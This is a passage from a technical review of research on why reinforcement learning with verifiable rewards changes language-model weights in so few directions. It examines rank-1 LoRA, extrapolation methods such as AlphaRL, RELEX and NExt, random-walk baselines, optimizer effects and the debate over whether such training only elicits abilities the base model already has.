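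Kazakov and Javat's models also reached similar accuracy through updates with different effective ranks. The full-training update had a higher effective rank than the LoRA update, and the two alternative adapters had higher effective ranks still. Models with similar accuracy on the training task may not have learned the same things, either. The fully trained model and the rank-16 LoRA model were about equal on the DeepMath problems, but on 60 AIME problems the fully trained model scored 1.35% and the LoRA model 9.95%. With so few AIME problems, this difference is only suggestive.

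Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and measured its similarity to the leading component of the weight change from full training. The overall similarity was close to zero in every layer, though the output directions were consistently closer to each other than the input directions were.

There are three problems with this evidence that LoRA finds a different solution. First, it is unclear whether the two runs used the same data. Ye and colleagues say in one place that the LoRA run used the same dataset as their earlier experiment, which for this model was Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. But when describing the setup, they say it used part of OpenThoughts, a collection of reasoning problems. If the LoRA run used OpenThoughts, the two runs learned different tasks, and differences between their updates would be unsurprising.

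The similarity formula is also wrong as printed. A cosine between matrices multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The printed formula takes the norm of the matrix of products instead of their sum, so the result can be small even for identical matrices. Comparing the leading component of the 3×3 example with itself would give 0.41 instead of 1. For a typical rank-1 matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the same comparison would give about 0.0007. If the code follows the printed formula, a score near zero carries no information. The formula may well be a misprint, but the paper's angles are safer evidence.

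For two rank-1 matrices, the correct cosine is the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions. A near-zero result can therefore come from the input directions alone, as it does in the pair of 3×3 matrices above. The finding that output directions are closer also doesn't show that they are close. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within about a degree of 90°, so one angle can be smaller than another and still indicate little agreement.

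Third, LoRA's starting point could explain why the input directions agree less. Ye and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts a layer's outputs, while the layer's inputs vary with context. Their derivation shows that the gradient for the output vector follows the error signal and the gradient for the input vector follows the layer's inputs. They assume that error signals are more consistent than inputs, but the derivation does not establish this.

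In standard LoRA, the output vector starts at zero and gets its direction entirely from training, while the input vector starts in a random direction. For a matrix with 4,096 input dimensions, the input vector's entries usually start at an average size of about 0.008. At a learning rate of 0.00001, changing an entry by that much would take nearly 800 steps in a consistent direction. The input vector may therefore still point largely in its random starting direction after training. Some evidence suggests this does little harm. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, a rank-32 variant that froze the random input directions scored 43.0%, slightly above ordinary LoRA at 42.5%.

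Two controls would make the alignment test much more informative. The first would compare the leading components of two full training runs that differ only in their random seed, to show how much agreement to expect without LoRA. The second would fix each matrix's input and output directions to those of the leading component from full training, and train only the strength, a single number per matrix. If this worked much better than the same training with random directions, the leading directions would be useful beyond the particular run that produced them. If random directions worked just as well, the success of low-rank training would be very weak evidence of where the gain from full training lies.

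## Does the change keep one direction during training, and can its end be predicted?

If training moves each weight matrix along a straight line, a laboratory could train for a short time, extend the line and skip the rest of the run. Two groups have built "rank-1" methods for doing this, but they use the term differently. AlphaRL, by Cai and colleagues, extends the leading component of ΔW, recomputed at every checkpoint. RELEX, by Wei and colleagues, extends the trajectory direction, which is the direction along which a matrix's entries move most over time. That direction, written as a matrix, can have any rank.

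### AlphaRL: extending the leading component

AlphaRL works as follows:

1. Train for a while, saving checkpoints, and find the leading component of each matrix's ΔW at each checkpoint.
2. Multiply the output direction u₁ by ασ₁, so that the resulting vector records the size of the rescaled component as well as its direction.
3. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500.
4. For each matrix, relate these vectors to the accuracies with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the weighted sum of the vector's entries that varies most closely with accuracy and fits a line to it.
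5. Set the accuracy to 1 and solve for the output vector.
6. Combine that vector with the input direction v₁ from the last checkpoint, and add the result to the base model.

The fitted line relates weights to accuracy, not to time. It also depends on test scores, because it uses accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks on which Cai and colleagues later evaluate the predicted model. They describe the accuracy in step 3 as relative accuracy, which requires the fully trained model's score to compute. They also call it test accuracy, in which case a target of 1 would mean a perfect score.

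The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks for three runs on Qwen3-8B-Base. The averages are recomputed from the individual benchmark scores because several of the published ones don't match those scores. The last column shows what share of the improvement remaining after 40% of training came from AlphaRL.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | AlphaRL from that point | Full training | Remaining gain supplied |
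|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 59% |
| RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 44% |

The claimed speed-up of up to 2.5 times comes from stopping training at 40%. The predicted DAPO model almost matches full training, but the other two predicted models miss much of the later improvement. The gap is largest on hard problems. On AIME 2024, AlphaRL raised the RLOO model's score from 16.7% to 17.9%, while full training reached 27.5%.

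Cai and colleagues also report that the PLS fits are close to linear, with an average R² of 0.914. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, so 1 is a perfect fit. This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because PLS can fit noise. With thousands of entries in each output vector and only a few dozen checkpoints, some weighted sum of the entries will follow almost any sequence of accuracies. If the entries were random numbers unrelated to accuracy, a short calculation gives an expected R² of about d/(d + T) for d entries and T checkpoints, which is 0.99 for 4,096 entries and 40 checkpoints.

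In a second, more informative experiment, Cai and colleagues sorted the matrices by R² and added the leading components of only about a third of them at a time. Accuracy was lower for groups with lower R². This suggests that R² helps indicate which matrices matter, but feed-forward matrices tended to have higher R² than attention matrices, so the type of matrix could explain part of the trend.

### RELEX: one direction for the whole path

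RELEX fits a line against time and uses no test scores in the fit:

1. Train for a short window, usually 75 or 100 steps, and save the model at every step.
2. For each matrix, flatten and stack the weight changes, apply SVD and keep the strongest direction, v.
3. Project each step's flattened ΔW onto v, which gives one coefficient per step.
4. Fit a straight line to the coefficients and read off its value at a later step.
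5. Multiply v by that value, fold the result back into a matrix and add it to the base matrix.

Wei and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps. The table compares RELEX's predictions with the fully trained models. The last column shows the share of the full gain reached by RELEX's prediction for step 100, which was made from a 75-step window.

| Model | Base | RELEX | Full training | Steps used | Gain reached in the prediction for step 100 |
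|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 15% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 20% | 67% |

RELEX recovers the whole gain for the two smaller models and 92% of it for the largest. Averaged over MATH and five competition benchmarks, it scores higher than full training for the smaller models (30.0% against 28.4%, and 43.0% against 42.3%) and slightly lower for the largest (46.2% against 47.1%).

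Wei and colleagues also rebuilt the observed checkpoints from the trajectory direction alone, and the rebuilt models kept most of the accuracy. This discards much less of ΔW than keeping only its leading component. Late in training, the cosine between the rebuilt and actual weight changes was about 0.9, so the trajectory direction accounted for roughly 80% of the squared norm of ΔW. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, the leading component accounted for under 4% of the squared norm.

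The researchers ran the ablations on the smallest model, changing one design choice at a time. For step 500, the usual method scored 71.6%. Keeping five trajectory directions instead of one gave 70.6%, keeping ten gave 70.5%, and fitting lines to the raw weights gave 70.7%. These differences are only about a point, though Wei and colleagues conclude that the projection removes noise. A small neural network did slightly better than a straight line at step 500, with 72.1%, and slightly worse at step 200. A cubic curve failed, with 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300.

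RELEX can also fail when the prediction reaches too far. The real runs stopped at step 500, so the later predictions in this table have no real checkpoint to match:

| Model | Window | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
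| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

With a 50-step window, the step-1000 prediction for Qwen3-8B-Base scores 22.7%, below the untrained model's 73.9%. The predictions for all three models score lower at step 1000 than at step 500 with that window, although the abstract gives extrapolation from 50 steps to 1,000 as an example of "continued improvement". A longer window helps the 8B model and hurts the 4B model, so there is no safe rule for choosing its length. Wei and colleagues recommend testing the choice for each family of models, but the 15% to 20% figure does not include that testing.

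### How straight is a random walk?

For most matrices, a straight line fits the RELEX coefficient with R² above 0.98. In a representative matrix, the first trajectory direction accounts for 81.4% of the variance in the top five directions. A path with no preferred direction would give similar figures, so they don't by themselves show that the path is orderly.

Suppose each training step adds an independent random vector with mean zero and an average squared length of 1, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. Any two steps are then almost perpendicular. The inner product between the position after s steps and the position after t steps therefore counts only the steps they share, which is min(s, t). RELEX's coefficients depend on the path only through these inner products. For a long walk, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the SVD gives

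coefficient of direction k ∝ sin((2k − 1)πt/2)

share of the variance = 8 / (π²(2k − 1)²)

The first direction accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the total variance. The next four account for 9.0%, 3.2%, 1.7% and 1.0%, so the first has 84.5% of the variance in the top five. The first direction's coefficient is sin(πt/2), a quarter of a sine wave, which rises steadily and flattens towards the end. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96.

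A random walk looks orderly in this analysis because its positions at nearby times share most of their steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived a closely related result in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They subtracted the path's average position first, whereas RELEX subtracts the base model. In their version, the first direction accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance, and the first two together account for roughly 80%. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made no difference in the limit of a long walk.

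Wei and colleagues also compared their predictions with the real weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which allows further comparisons with the random walk:

| Measurement | RELEX | Random walk with no drift |
|---|---|---|
| First direction's share of the top five | 81.4% (one matrix) | 84.5% |
| R² of a straight line through its coefficient | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
| Cosine between rebuilt and real change at step 100 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
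| Where that cosine peaks | near step 400 | near step 370 |
| Cosine between predicted and real change, steps 100 and 500 | 0.72 and 0.35 | 0.78 and 0.35 |
| Norm of predicted change ÷ norm of real change, steps 100 and 500 | 1.26 and 2.70 | 1.17 and 2.47 |

The rebuilt changes use all 500 steps, and the predicted ones use only the first 75. In a random walk, the steps after the first 75 are perpendicular to those before, so the cosine falls as 0.90 × √(75/T), where T is the predicted step. The measured values nearly match this formula. A random walk would therefore produce most of the path geometry that RELEX reports.

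The R² above 0.98 is the best sign that the change is more than a random walk. Adding a steady drift to the random walk raises its R² to 0.98 once the drift makes up about 30% of the squared norm of the final change. But a drift that large would also raise the first direction's share of the top five to about 88%, and the reported share of 81.4% is lower than even a random walk without drift would give. The reported share comes from a single matrix, so the mismatch may not be typical.

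Real networks sometimes drift clearly in one direction during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the path of the weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled a random walk with a large drift. The path's main direction accounted for more of the movement than it would in a random walk without drift.

### The accuracy of the predicted models

The scores of the predicted models are far better evidence than the fits, because a random walk would not make a model better at mathematics. The scores show that the early steps contain a useful direction and that moving further along it helps, up to a point.

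These results don't show that RELEX predicts where the weights will end up. Its predicted change from the base model at step 500 has a cosine of 0.35 with the real change and is 2.7 times as large in norm, which puts the predicted weights roughly 2.5 times as far from the real ones as the base model's weights are. Yet the predicted model scores 71.6%, compared with 48.2% for the base model. Extrapolation evidently produces a different model that is about as accurate as the one actually trained to step 500.

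The same two numbers may help explain why long-range predictions fail. The predicted change goes about 95% as far as the real change in the real change's direction (2.70 × 0.35), but it also has a perpendicular part about 2.5 times as large as the entire real change. At step 500 that part does little harm to the smallest model, but it keeps growing as the prediction extends further. This explanation is untested, because Wei and colleagues did not remove the perpendicular part and measure accuracy again.

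The last column of the RELEX table also shows that most of the gain comes from steps that RELEX observes. The prediction for step 100 goes only 25 steps beyond the window and has between 67% and 84% of the full gain. Extending the prediction to step 500 with the same 75-step window adds 3.8 points for the smallest model, 6.0 for the 4B model and 3.3 for the 8B model. Extrapolation still saves a worthwhile amount of training, because real training takes hundreds of steps to make those last improvements.

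Simpler methods come close. Wei and colleagues extended a line through two saved checkpoints, without SVD, and scored 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2% on MATH, which is 1.2, 2.8 and 0.2 points below RELEX. AlphaRL scored 67.3%, 80.7% and 85.0% with the same share of training. For the 8B model, isolating one trajectory direction therefore adds almost nothing to the benefit of extending a straight line.

### Straight lines in individual weights

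The two-checkpoint method comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, which first appeared that January as *Not All Steps Are Informative*. They fitted a separate line to every weight that changed during training, without using SVD. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 in 12 reinforcement-learning runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, compared with 0.43 in an SFT run.

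For comparison, fitting a separate line to each weight explains 60% of the variance of a driftless random walk when all weights are pooled. The average R² per weight is lower, about 0.44, because the lines tend to fit better for weights that move a lot. The SFT run therefore looks much like a random walk, while the reinforcement-learning runs are clearly straighter. This is better evidence for a steady drift than the RELEX coefficients are.

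It can also fit with them. Steady drift builds up faster than random movement, so longer runs should look straighter. Wang and colleagues' main run lasted at least 1,200 steps, while Wei and colleagues' runs lasted 500.

Rounding can make a weight's path look straighter than it is. If a stored weight changes only once during training, a line fitted to its values has an R² of up to 0.75, with the maximum when the change comes halfway through. Such jumps could account for some of the weights above Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, but they can't alone produce a median of 0.87.

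The comparison with SFT is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues write that SFT used the same base model, but their table lists a different one. It also lists an SFT learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the usual rate in their reinforcement-learning runs. In reinforcement learning, raising the learning rate tenfold barely changed the median R², from 0.85 to 0.84. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent lowered it to 0.81, so AdamW's smoothing of successive updates is not the main cause of the high R².

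Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noisy rewards. They argue that random effects on individual tokens cancel out over many steps, while the most common patterns push the weights the same way each time. To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of the training signal for some tokens. This made the path straighter, raising the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, but still not as straight as in any of the reinforcement-learning runs. More noise eventually lowered R² again.

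The model's outputs changed almost linearly too. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to every token in fixed solutions written by the base model. The median R² of the linear fits was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely in some of these solutions, while the probabilities of tokens in arithmetic changed little.

Extending the weights along these lines raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. With a line through steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at around predicted step 900. Wang and colleagues therefore alternated between training and extrapolation. When they followed every 20 real steps with 100 predicted ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100. This is their headline speed-up of 6.1 times. To reach 40%, they used longer stretches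 of training and needed 900 real steps, a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

### Why another group found that lines predict badly

Chen and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of an RLVR run and used them to predict the leading component at the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than using the average of the five actual values.

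The same series of numbers can give both results. Suppose a value rises steadily from 1 to 10 over ten checkpoints and then slows, reaching 10.2, 10.4, 10.6, 10.8 and 11.0. A line fitted to all 15 points has an R² of 0.95. A line fitted to the first ten predicts 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the last five, and its R² on those five is −87. The second test is much harsher because the last five values vary so little that even modest errors are large in comparison.

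Wei and colleagues' R² above 0.98 measures how well a line fits one coefficient per matrix on the same steps used to fit the line. Chen and colleagues tested predictions of many separate values at steps not used in the fit. They also computed a new leading component at each checkpoint, so its directions could change, while RELEX keeps one direction throughout. Wei and colleagues' own predicted weights also matched the real ones poorly at later steps. The two papers therefore disagree less about the weights than about how much poor weight predictions affect accuracy.

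Chen and colleagues' alternative, NExt, trains a small neural network to predict the change:

1. Train with rank-64 LoRA for 150 steps, saving a checkpoint every ten steps.
2. For each matrix and checkpoint, compute the change since the base model, the change since the previous checkpoint and the change over the next 50 steps.
3. Reduce each of these changes to its leading component.
4. Train the network to predict the third change from the first two.
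5. Apply it to the last checkpoint, and add 1.5 times the predicted change to the weights.
6. Train for another 100 steps.

NExt thus uses 250 real steps in place of 400, a saving of 37.5%. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the two larger models and on two for the smaller ones:

| Model | Base | GRPO, 250 steps | AlphaRL, 250 steps | NExt, 250 steps | GRPO, 400 steps |
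|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.9% | 18.9% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23.5% | 29.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 23.1% | 21.6% | 24.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 20.8% | 26.3% | 25.0% | 28.3% | 27.7% |

NExt matches or slightly beats 400 steps of GRPO on all four models. On three of them, AlphaRL does worse than ordinary GRPO with the same number of steps, so its advantage in Cai and colleagues' experiments did not carry over to this setting.

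NExt's results depend partly on the final 100 steps of real training. Immediately after the extrapolation, the 1.5B model scored 18.8% and the 3B model 29.1%, both below their final scores. LoRA also helped, as the final scores fell to 19.8% and 28.7% when Chen and colleagues trained all the weights instead.

The NExt ablations removed LoRA and each of the network's two inputs, but none replaced the network with a straight line while leaving the rest of the method unchanged, so it is unclear how much of NExt's advantage comes from modelling a curved path. Wei and colleagues did compare the two in their ablation, and a neural network and a straight line performed about equally well.

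## Why would this kind of training need so few directions?

The leading component of an RLVR weight change stands out above noise and, once amplified, restores most of the gain. Rank-1 LoRA also often learns as much as full training. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the algebra of gradients, the small amount of information in rewards, a tendency to stay close to the base model, and the possibility that RLVR only brings out abilities the model already has. Existing experiments can test each explanation, at least roughly.

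### One token's gradient has rank 1, but a batch's does not

Ye and colleagues start from a single token. For a weight matrix with output h = Wx, let δ be the vector that records how much the token's log-probability changes with each entry of h. A small change dW alters h by dW x, and so alters the log-probability by δᵀ dW x. The weight in row i and column j contributes δᵢxⱼ times its own change, so the gradient is

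∇ log π = δxᵀ

For each token, RLVR multiplies a rank-1 matrix by the answer's advantage, then averages the results over tokens. Ye and colleagues take this average of rank-1 matrices as support for rank-1 dominance.

Rank-1 matrices that point in different directions can add up to any rank, so a rank-1 gradient for each token doesn't imply a low-rank update. In the runs by Cai and colleagues, each optimization step used 512 answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a step would sum about half a million outer products, and 4,096 independent ones are enough to give a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix full rank. A single token's gradient is exactly rank 1 only near the top of the model. Lower down, the same matrix also processes the earlier tokens, which affect the current one through attention, so one token's gradient is a sum of many outer products.

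The same algebra applies to SFT, with a coefficient of 1 in place of the advantage, so the derivation can't explain any difference between the two methods.

A stronger version looks at what the tokens share. Write g for the advantage times δ. The average gradient then splits exactly into two parts:

average of gxᵀ = (average g)(average x)ᵀ + covariance of g and x

The first part has rank 1. It dominates if inputs have a large common part and the weighted error signals agree on average. But this could also happen in SFT, so the explanation must also include something specific to rewards. When Chen and colleagues used random rewards as a control, most of the concentration in their gradients disappeared although the algebra stayed the same, which suggests that such a factor exists.

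Successive RLVR gradients look almost unrelated. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each gradient with the running average of earlier gradients and found a cosine of 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' suggestion that the gradients settle into a common direction.

A weak common direction could still build up unnoticed. Suppose 0.02% of each step's squared norm lies along one shared rank-1 direction and the rest is independent noise. Two steps would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.0002. Over 270 steps, the length of Mukherjee and colleagues' main runs, the shared part would grow to about 5% of the squared norm of ΔW. The leading component's share in Cai and colleagues' DAPO run was close to that, at just under 4%.

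### Adam can hide a concentrated gradient

AdamW's rescaling can do more than raise the rank of an update. Its first step keeps little more than the signs of the gradient, which can erase a dominant component:

```
gradient  =  100   10          signs  =  1    1
              10   −1                    1   −1
```

The gradient's leading component contains 99.96% of its energy, but the matrix of signs has two equal singular values, so its leading component contains only 50%. AdamW can therefore turn a nearly rank-1 gradient into an update with no preferred direction, which may explain part of the long tail in ΔW.

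Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training with simpler optimizers. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) follows the gradient without rescaling individual weights. RMSProp rescales but has no momentum. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with GRPO. The effective-rank scores appear to be percentages of the maximum, and accuracy is the mean score on six benchmarks, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens.

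| Optimizer | Rescales each weight | Uses momentum | Weights unchanged | Effective rank of ΔW | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 91.30% | 88.5 | 69.5% |
| RMSProp | yes | no | 86.47% | 85.0 | 71.1% |
| SGD with momentum | no | yes | 99.99% | 25.9 | 67.3% |
| SGD | no | no | 99.99% | 26.1 | 70.0% |

Rescaling is associated with high-rank updates, while momentum makes little difference to rank. Since SGD matches AdamW's accuracy, most of the directions in an AdamW update are probably unnecessary for reaching that accuracy.

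The size of the gain is unclear because the model had already learned to reason before these runs and the comparison gives no starting score. The low rank under SGD could also result from how few weights changed. If 0.01% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weight changes are non-zero, or about 1,700 entries, the rank can't exceed 41% of the maximum, whatever the model learned. A better test would be to extract the leading component from the SGD runs and add it back without amplification. If Adam's rescaling buries the useful direction, that component should recover more of the gain than Adam's unamplified component does.

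### How few bits the checker supplies

A checker that marks answers only as right or wrong supplies at most one bit per answer. Morris and colleagues use this to explain why tiny updates work in reinforcement learning. They argue that the text of the sampled answers, though plentiful, has no useful signal about the task without the rewards.

Their GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data. That makes 90,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, each carrying at most one bit, for a total of about 11 kilobytes. Predictable verdicts carry less information. If 90% of answers are right, each verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, and the total falls to about 42,000 bits.

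SFT targets contain more information. The information in a written solution is the number of bits needed to specify its tokens to a model that can already guess many of them. If we assume half a bit per token, a 200-token solution contains 100 bits, and 7,500 such solutions contain 750,000 bits. If each solution were instead a 5,000-token reasoning trace, the total would be about 19 million bits.

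The limit for reinforcement learning is sound because the verdicts alone determine the trained model if the base model, problems, code and random seeds are fixed. Someone could store the trained model as a list of 90,000 verdicts and rebuild it by replaying the training.

But a limit on how much information a run must store does not determine the rank of the weight change. Suppose a run has a single verdict, and the algorithm adds a fixed full-rank matrix to the weights if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. The change contains one bit of information but has full rank. Conversely, the rank-1 LoRA update for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers, which at 16 bits each can store 48 million bits, over 500 times what the GSM8K verdicts could supply.

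The information argument therefore explains why rank-1 LoRA has enough capacity for RLVR. It also fits Thinking Machines' finding that low-rank runs fall behind in supervised training on larger datasets. But it does not explain why full training, which has no rank limit, would concentrate the gain in the leading component.

### Small descriptions and guarantees about new problems

A change that takes few bits to describe has a further use, which is to guarantee how well a model will do on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived such guarantees for Qwen3.5-4B. With 95% confidence, true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy on training problems minus a penalty, whose main term is

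√(C ln 2 / 2m)

Here C is the number of bits needed to write down the weight change, and m is the number of training problems. A short description leaves few possible changes to choose from, so the chosen one is unlikely to fit the training problems by luck.

They trained a teacher with RLVR and rank-64 LoRA. They then used on-policy distillation to train a student with TinyLoRA, adjusting 16 numbers in each of 249 matrices, and rounded all 3,984 numbers to five levels. The result for mathematics took 7,726 bits to describe. With 456,285 problems, the main penalty in the guarantee is 7.7 percentage points, and smaller terms for sampling bring the total to about 11. A change that took a million bits would have a main penalty of 87 points, making the guarantee worthless.

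Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, but they recovered a smaller share of the gain, because that accuracy includes what the base model could already do. The base model scored only 0.04 on the database task, which required a strict output format, so some of the gain on that task may come only from learning the format.

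These students also test the information argument. Each teacher learned from 200 steps of 64 problems with eight answers each, or 102,400 verdicts. For the three tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, the students' changes took between 3,426 and 7,726 bits to store, 13 to 30 times fewer than the verdicts could carry. Yet training the same kind of tiny adapter directly with RLVR gave lower rewards than distillation did. A lack of storage can't have caused this gap, since the distilled adapter was no bigger. Learning from one verdict per answer was evidently harder than learning from a teacher's assessment of every token.

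As with other TinyLoRA updates, a short description does not mean a low rank. Each student's update could use up to 16 directions per matrix, and these add no bits to the description because training does not choose them.

### Staying close to the base model

The first cause Cai and colleagues propose is that RLVR learns from the model's own answers. They cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who argue in *RL's Razor* that such on-policy training finds solutions close to the base model. "Close" here means a small KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

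Suppose the base model solves a problem 25% of the time. Discarding its wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their original proportions gives a model that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other always-right model is closer to the original. The divergence between the two is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. Training the model to reproduce one particular solution moves it further, by about 10 bits if the base model would have written that solution one time in a thousand.

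They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution the model can represent. In experiments on a chemistry task, reinforcement learning's use of answers sampled from the current model mattered more than its penalty for wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT.

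None of this implies low rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank weight changes for every algorithm. Strict rank is a crude measure, so these changes could still have a strong leading component, but there is no obvious reason a limit on divergence would produce one. The limit restricts how far the model's outputs move, and many small weight changes in different directions can satisfy it as easily as one larger change.

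Cai and colleagues' figures don't support this explanation either. If learning from the model's own answers concentrated the weight change, on-policy distillation should be more concentrated than distillation on fixed answers. But the leading component had 10.5% of the norm with on-policy distillation and 12.6% with fixed answers. The comparison is rough because the two models had different starting points.

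They next suggest that the techniques used to stabilize training, including a penalty on KL divergence, are a cause. But their DAPO run, which had the largest leading share of the methods they compared, used no such penalty. It did use clipping, and nobody has measured how the leading share changes without it. They also cite earlier evidence that training on about 20% of tokens can match training on all of them. That would cut the number of outer products in a gradient fivefold, which still leaves far more than a full-rank matrix needs.

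### A switch for abilities the model already has?

If the base model can already solve the problems but usually starts its answers badly, training might only need to change how it starts. A rank-1 matrix is well suited to making one adjustment whenever an answer begins, because it detects one input direction and adds one output direction.

Cai and colleagues tested this by taking answers from the model rebuilt from its leading components, cutting them off after the first few tokens, and having the base model continue. Given 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, the base model came close to the fully trained model's accuracy.

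They also fed the trained model's answers to the base model and marked each place where the base model's most likely next token differed from the one in the answer. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer of these differences than SFT or distillation. These differences were typically at openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "But" or "Wait". Adding the leading components to the base model removed many of them.

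An opening like "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" contains no mathematics, so the base model must have supplied the solution that followed. This is good evidence that much of the gain came from abilities the base model already had. It is weaker evidence about why one component suffices, because Cai and colleagues describe no control with a fixed opening sentence. If the same stock phrase worked for every problem, a prompt could deliver most of the gain without changing the weights. The leading components would be doing something more specific if only openings written for each problem worked.

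*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The RLVR models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k was large. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 26%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If, after training, the model always solves the first problem and never the second, both scores become 50%, so it is more reliable on a single attempt but solves fewer problems over many attempts.

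Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit those of the RLVR model, whereas distillation can add new patterns of reasoning. However, their method gives credit for lucky guesses when k is large, especially if the answer is a small whole number.

Others dispute that this limit is inherent to reinforcement learning. The ProRL paper argues that unusually long reinforcement-learning runs expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limit to a lack of signal, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight answers will contain no correct answer.

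Their remedy has three rounds. In each round, they sample 256 answers per problem to find the problems near the limit of the model's ability, fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of those problems, and then continue with GRPO. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. So training that is mostly reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the new solutions may have come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' view of distillation.

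### What the dispute predicts about rank

If RLVR only brings out existing abilities, the leading component should remain sufficient however long training lasts. If it adds abilities, the number of components needed should grow as the model learns new kinds of problems, because each kind may depend on different inputs and require different outputs. Either prediction could fail, since a new skill could fit into one component per matrix, and bringing out many separate existing skills could take many.

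The limited evidence on longer training favours the first prediction. Cai and colleagues' rebuilt models matched the full ones better late in training than early, and the gradients Chen and colleagues measured became more concentrated over time. But most of these runs covered only mathematics, which the base models already knew well.

Results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. In the Kuhn poker run, the leading component recovered 95% of the gain in win rate, although the game is very simple. On the Enigmata logic puzzles, Kazakov and Javat's rank-8 LoRA fell well short of full training. This would fit the idea that new skills need more directions, but each method was run only once, and LoRA may have learned more slowly.

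A direct test would combine the two lines of research. Researchers could sort problems by whether the base model solves them within 256 attempts, as Cai, Fang and colleagues do, train for thousands of steps, and rebuild the model from increasing numbers of components at their natural strength. If one component recovered the gain on problems the base model could already solve, but recovering the gain on the rest took many more, both sides would be partly right. None of the studies discussed here has made this comparison.

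## What is lost when only the leading component is kept?

Cai and colleagues discarded most of ΔW and rebuilt models from its leading components. These models kept nearly all their accuracy in mathematics. Ye and colleagues concluded that the discarded part raises training rewards without improving reasoning, and that it preserves abilities other than mathematics. Their results show losses outside mathematics, but both explanations are doubtful.

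### Discarding the rest every ten steps

Ye and colleagues call their training experiment periodic rank-1 substitution. After every ten steps of GRPO, they compute the accumulated ΔW, keep only its leading component, add that to the base model and continue training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles, with 1,000 held out for testing, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Each update used 32 questions with eight answers per question.

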